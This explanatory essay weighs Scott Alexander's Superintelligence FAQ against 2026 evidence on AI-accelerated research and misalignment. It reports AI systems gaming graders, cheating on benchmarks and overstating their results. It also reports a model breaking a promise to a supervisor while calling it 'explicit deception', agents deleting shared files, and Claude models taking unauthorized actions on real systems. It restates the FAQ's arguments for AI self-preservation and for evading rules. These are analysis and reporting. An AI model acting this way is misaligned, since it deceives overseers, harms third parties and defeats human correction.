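Alexander sided mainly with Christiano on self-improvement. Codex, an OpenAI model that helped people program, had probably made AI research a little easier, but it had not brought superintelligence within a few days' reach. Alexander saw no particular evidence that the next steps would be different. His closing verdict, "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally", described the audience's views. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus still gave Christiano's prediction a 69% chance after the debate, about 4% lower than before. Even Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third. The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2008, was more skeptical and expected a transition over decades, like the Industrial Revolution.

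### AI's contribution to AI research in 2026

The best evidence on the loop so far comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR staff studied AI research at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

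Most of the public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

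Outsiders can't check much of the rest. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed a majority of the evidence it found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, both needed to estimate *d*. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this on trust. Anthropic did not pay METR for the study.

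Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the models the public has seen fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation. He also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's result surprised at least some people who follow the subject closely.

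Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, doubling or tripling the pace of algorithmic progress requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

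Alexander's example ignores experiments and assumes that an AI makes discoveries faster in proportion to how much faster it thinks. If experiments matter as much as thinking and the hardware for them stays fixed, each interval is √0.9 (about 0.949) times the last, and the blow-up comes after about 175 days instead of 90. If *d* is also 1.05, including experiments delays the blow-up from 164 days to more than six years. Cotra herself warns that the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year.

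AI does much worse when it has to do the research alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had not seen. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain once Epoch allowed for its slower training, apparently by borrowing from older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 claimed an improvement that its method had not produced. Both models reran near-identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated how original the results were. Newer models that probably knew the paper from training did better but still couldn't match its method, so they also had trouble carrying out a good idea.

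This study covered one task based on one paper, and its models were older than the best ones METR saw data on. But its result is compatible with METR's, which also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Apparently, current AI can make human researchers much faster but cannot replace them.

Alexander's critical-mass picture doesn't obviously include this stage. The pace of progress doubled before AI could do the whole job, much as Christiano predicted, and a doubling is more than a modest benefit. This doesn't rule out a later runaway. In Alexander's own example, the pace has only doubled by day 45, the halfway point, so a measurement taken then would roughly match METR's.

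### AI 2027 and its revisions

Alexander wrote about AI self-improvement again as a co-author of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. That is much slower than the FAQ's fast takeoff and closer to its moderate one. Alexander mainly rewrote his colleagues' material in a more engaging style, so the dates don't reliably reflect his own forecasts.

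Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who wrote *AI 2027* with Alexander and others, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. The scenario had models scoring 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. They also found that AI was contributing less to AI research than predicted, largely because they had lowered their estimate of AI's initial contribution. At 65% of the scenario's pace, its takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

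After the METR study changed their minds, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, dated 10 November 2026, that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. The byline names four of the six authors, not including Alexander.

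Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of such an AI before 2029. The new forecast therefore depends heavily on a single study whose best evidence is secret. Under the group's own model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance, and they could not settle on why the model was wrong.

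## Misaligned goals in the FAQ and in language models

Even the fastest self-improvement would be harmless if the resulting AI wanted what its makers wanted, but Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* argues that it easily might not. In the FAQ's cancer and pi examples, programmers write a goal into the machine. Developers don't build language models that way, so some of the argument no longer holds up well, but experiments now support other parts.

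### Cancer and pi

Programmers who want an AI to cure cancer have to give it the final goal and let it choose the steps, because they wouldn't need the AI if they already knew the steps. Alexander supposes that the AI weighs how much cancer it removes, how quickly, and how likely it is to succeed. Launching every nuclear missile and killing everyone does well on all three, since it leaves no cancer, takes very little time and is more reliable than an untested drug. People reject the plan at once because they balance thousands of other considerations, none of which are in the goal.

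Alexander calls a goal closed-ended if it has a clear endpoint, like finding the first hundred digits of pi, and open-ended if it means doing something as much as possible, like finding as many digits as possible within a year. An AI with the open-ended goal might be able to calculate a trillion digits in that year on its own computer. It could instead spend a month trying to take over the supercomputer TaihuLight, which is 200 times faster, and use the other eleven months to calculate about 183 trillion, which Alexander rounds up to 200 trillion. If the AI loses only the month when it fails, trying is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of success is better than about 1 in 2,200. If its owners would switch it off for failing, the chance must be better than about 1 in 180. By the same reasoning, the AI would benefit from taking over every other computer, and then taking control of civilization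 to build more.

An AI told to calculate a hundred digits of pi has much less to gain from a bigger computer than one told to calculate as many as possible. Bostrom argues in his book that even closed-ended goals could cause problems, because an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be perfectly certain of its count and might keep gathering resources to check it.

The pi calculator also has a reason to resist being switched off, since it would find no more digits. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that AIs with very different final goals will share a few subgoals, and Alexander lists three. An AI will want to preserve itself, because it can't pursue its goal if it no longer exists. It will want to keep its goal stable, because it would stop working toward that goal if it were reprogrammed. And it will want power, which helps with almost any goal. Even an AI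 that wanted humanity to flourish would have these subgoals.

### Rules, wishes and shared morality

Alexander thinks rules fail because they don't change the AI's goal. An AI told to cure cancer without killing anybody still prefers to use the missiles, so it looks for a way around the rule. It might delete the rule from its own code or, if a second rule forbids that, copy itself to another computer without the rules. The wording of a rule can also cause trouble. A rule against killing may seem to permit releasing a deadly virus, since the virus does the killing. A rule against causing any death may forbid the cure itself, since one of a million people it saves will probably go on to murder someone.

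An AI told to do what people want could change what they want, and telling it to make them happy is no safer. Alexander cites Jeremy Bentham's idea that morality means maximizing pleasure, which, taken literally, would mean kidnapping people and electrically stimulating their brains.

Alexander hopes for an AI that shares human morality. Such an AI would want to cure cancer for the same reasons people do and would have no interest in loopholes. It could refuse if the head of Google told it to take over the world, but it might also refuse to work on cancer if it thought global warming was more urgent. Alexander's argument about goal stability implies that this approach is risky, because an AI whose morality was slightly wrong would resist correction as firmly as the pi calculator. He admits that a single bug might be disastrous.

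### Common sense from text

Alexander writes that computers do exactly what people tell them, "with no common sense", and that superintelligences won't have any "unless we give it to them". Language models acquired a good deal of common sense as a by-product of learning to predict text. In the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer more likely. The text includes medical advice, court judgments, complaints about bad service and stories about wishes that go wrong. To predict all this well, a model has to learn what people usually mean and what they would object to. Developers then train it on examples and ratings of answers so that it uses this knowledge when responding to instructions. No programmer had to list the thousands of considerations, and a current model can easily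 explain why releasing a virus breaks a rule against killing.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this success counts against older warnings from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's Nate Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting human preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task", but Barnett thought GPT-4 was already pretty good at it. He concluded that human values must be easier to specify than MIRI had suggested, because developers now had a system that could tell them which outcomes are good about as well as an average person. He stressed that he was not accusing MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand human values.

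Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to be able to predict what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to want the same things. One of Yudkowsky's old thought experiments features a wish-granting device that is bad at understanding language. They said the argument would still hold if the device were good at conversation, because someone would still have to give it the right goals. They conceded that AI had become good at language earlier than they expected.

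Passages in the FAQ support both sides. In section 4.1, Alexander says a superintelligence would know that people don't want it to cure cancer by destroying the world, but would do it anyway because its command doesn't mention what people want. He compares this to people using condoms even though they know why evolution gave them a sex drive. This is essentially MIRI's reply, which came seven years later. But he also describes an AI following a rule it doesn't understand, and treats putting human morality into a computer as an unsolved problem. Barnett's argument is strong against those passages. Alexander also considered asking an AI to work out "that thing that makes intuitive sense to humans but is hard to explain", which is close to what language models learn from text.

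In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also doubted that the gap between understanding and caring was large in practice. He thought it conceivable that GPT-4 could predict human morality without caring about it, but more plausible that its good behavior would carry over to new situations, as a person's does. Researchers have since found ways to test this.

### Knowing what people want and doing something else

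A model that wants good grades and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with the developers'. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

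| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any invented documents, so those documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it was striking, the model wrote that leadership treats broken commitments as serious failures, but that the grader would only run tests. It then wrote "This is explicit deception" and went ahead.

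o3's behavior fits Alexander's claim that an AI can understand what people want without acting on it. But o3 was pursuing a good grade, a goal nobody had given it, while the cancer AI pursues the goal it was given. The FAQ's research question about learners that maximize their own reward signal is a closer precedent.

The late version was also much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences in a test about falsifying reports. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader on harmless details too, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, although the trend was unclear on some tests. These results come from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Because the model had no safety training, they are better evidence about what reinforcement learning does by itself than about the models companies release.

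The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests released models, on 1 December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes a case of cheating that resembles the cancer example on a small scale, in which an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

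Cheating rates differ so much between models, even from one company, that cheating can hardly be an automatic result of capability. A low rate is still only weak evidence that a model cares about what its user wants, because a model that seeks good grades will also behave well if it thinks honesty earns them. We also can't infer much from it about how a model behaves in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and that 94% did when the teammate's cheat had been accepted.

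The evidence for Alexander's pessimism about rules is mixed. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a cybersecurity benchmark and told them not to cheat. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted toward other methods, and four models cheated more after a warning. The shift resembles the search for loopholes that Alexander described. But he expected an AI to follow a rule only when it found no loophole, whereas a few sentences of instruction prevented about three quarters of the cheating.

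The most serious cases happened outside a simulation. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic at first accepted the models' statements that they thought everything was simulated. It later found that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real, and had recklessly pursued their exercises even when this could cause harm. It then reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of real harm when the evidence that the systems were real was clearer, but stopped only when it was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it saw hints that nobody had authorized the attack, so it was at least partly sensitive to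 what people wanted.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. In all these tests, the models were told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards, so we can't infer from the results how often Claude would do such things in ordinary use.

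### Testing an AI while it is weak

Alexander gives a second reason to distrust a weak AI's good behavior, besides the risk that it is hiding its aims. The AI may be sincere and still change its methods as it becomes more capable. With only human abilities, its best way to fight cancer is medical research, but a superintelligence could eliminate cancer by using missiles to kill everyone. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the company later found in the security incidents. The audits failed to predict how a model would act in an unfamiliar situation, which makes Alexander's worry more plausible but doesn't show that a weak AI was hiding its aims.

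### Where an AI's goals come from

In the FAQ, a programmer gives the AI a badly worded goal. MIRI's introduction *The Problem* (2025) argues instead that developers grow an AI system more than they design it. They adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and a good score doesn't reveal which goals produced it. Even a perfectly worded command might therefore achieve nothing, because the AI could already have picked up other goals in training. The o3 results fit this account better than they fit the cancer example. Alexander's remark about contraception also fits it better, since evolution selected people for reproduction and left them with a desire for sex. Alexander wanted more research, while MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

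One objection to both is that intelligence alone doesn't give a system goals. The pi argument begins with an AI that already plans, acts and pursues a result for a whole year. A language model trained only to predict text has learned a great deal but has no goals of its own. It continues whatever text someone gives it, and it has no goal that would be thwarted if they stopped. Agency has to develop in further training, so Omohundro's subgoals don't follow from intelligence alone, and it might be possible to build very capable systems with little agency.

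The objection is a good criticism of the FAQ, which says almost nothing about how an AI comes to pursue a goal. It is less reassuring about future systems, because companies deliberately train for agency. Customers want an AI that can finish a long job, and *The Problem* argues that solving hard problems over long periods already requires a system to keep steering toward an outcome despite obstacles. In Anthropic's four incidents, the Claude models persisted like the pi calculator, working on a single exercise for between 10 and 34 hours. But Anthropic found no sign that they tried to evade oversight or had goals beyond the exercise, such as the pi calculator's goals of preserving itself and taking over the world, and some of them tried to stop.
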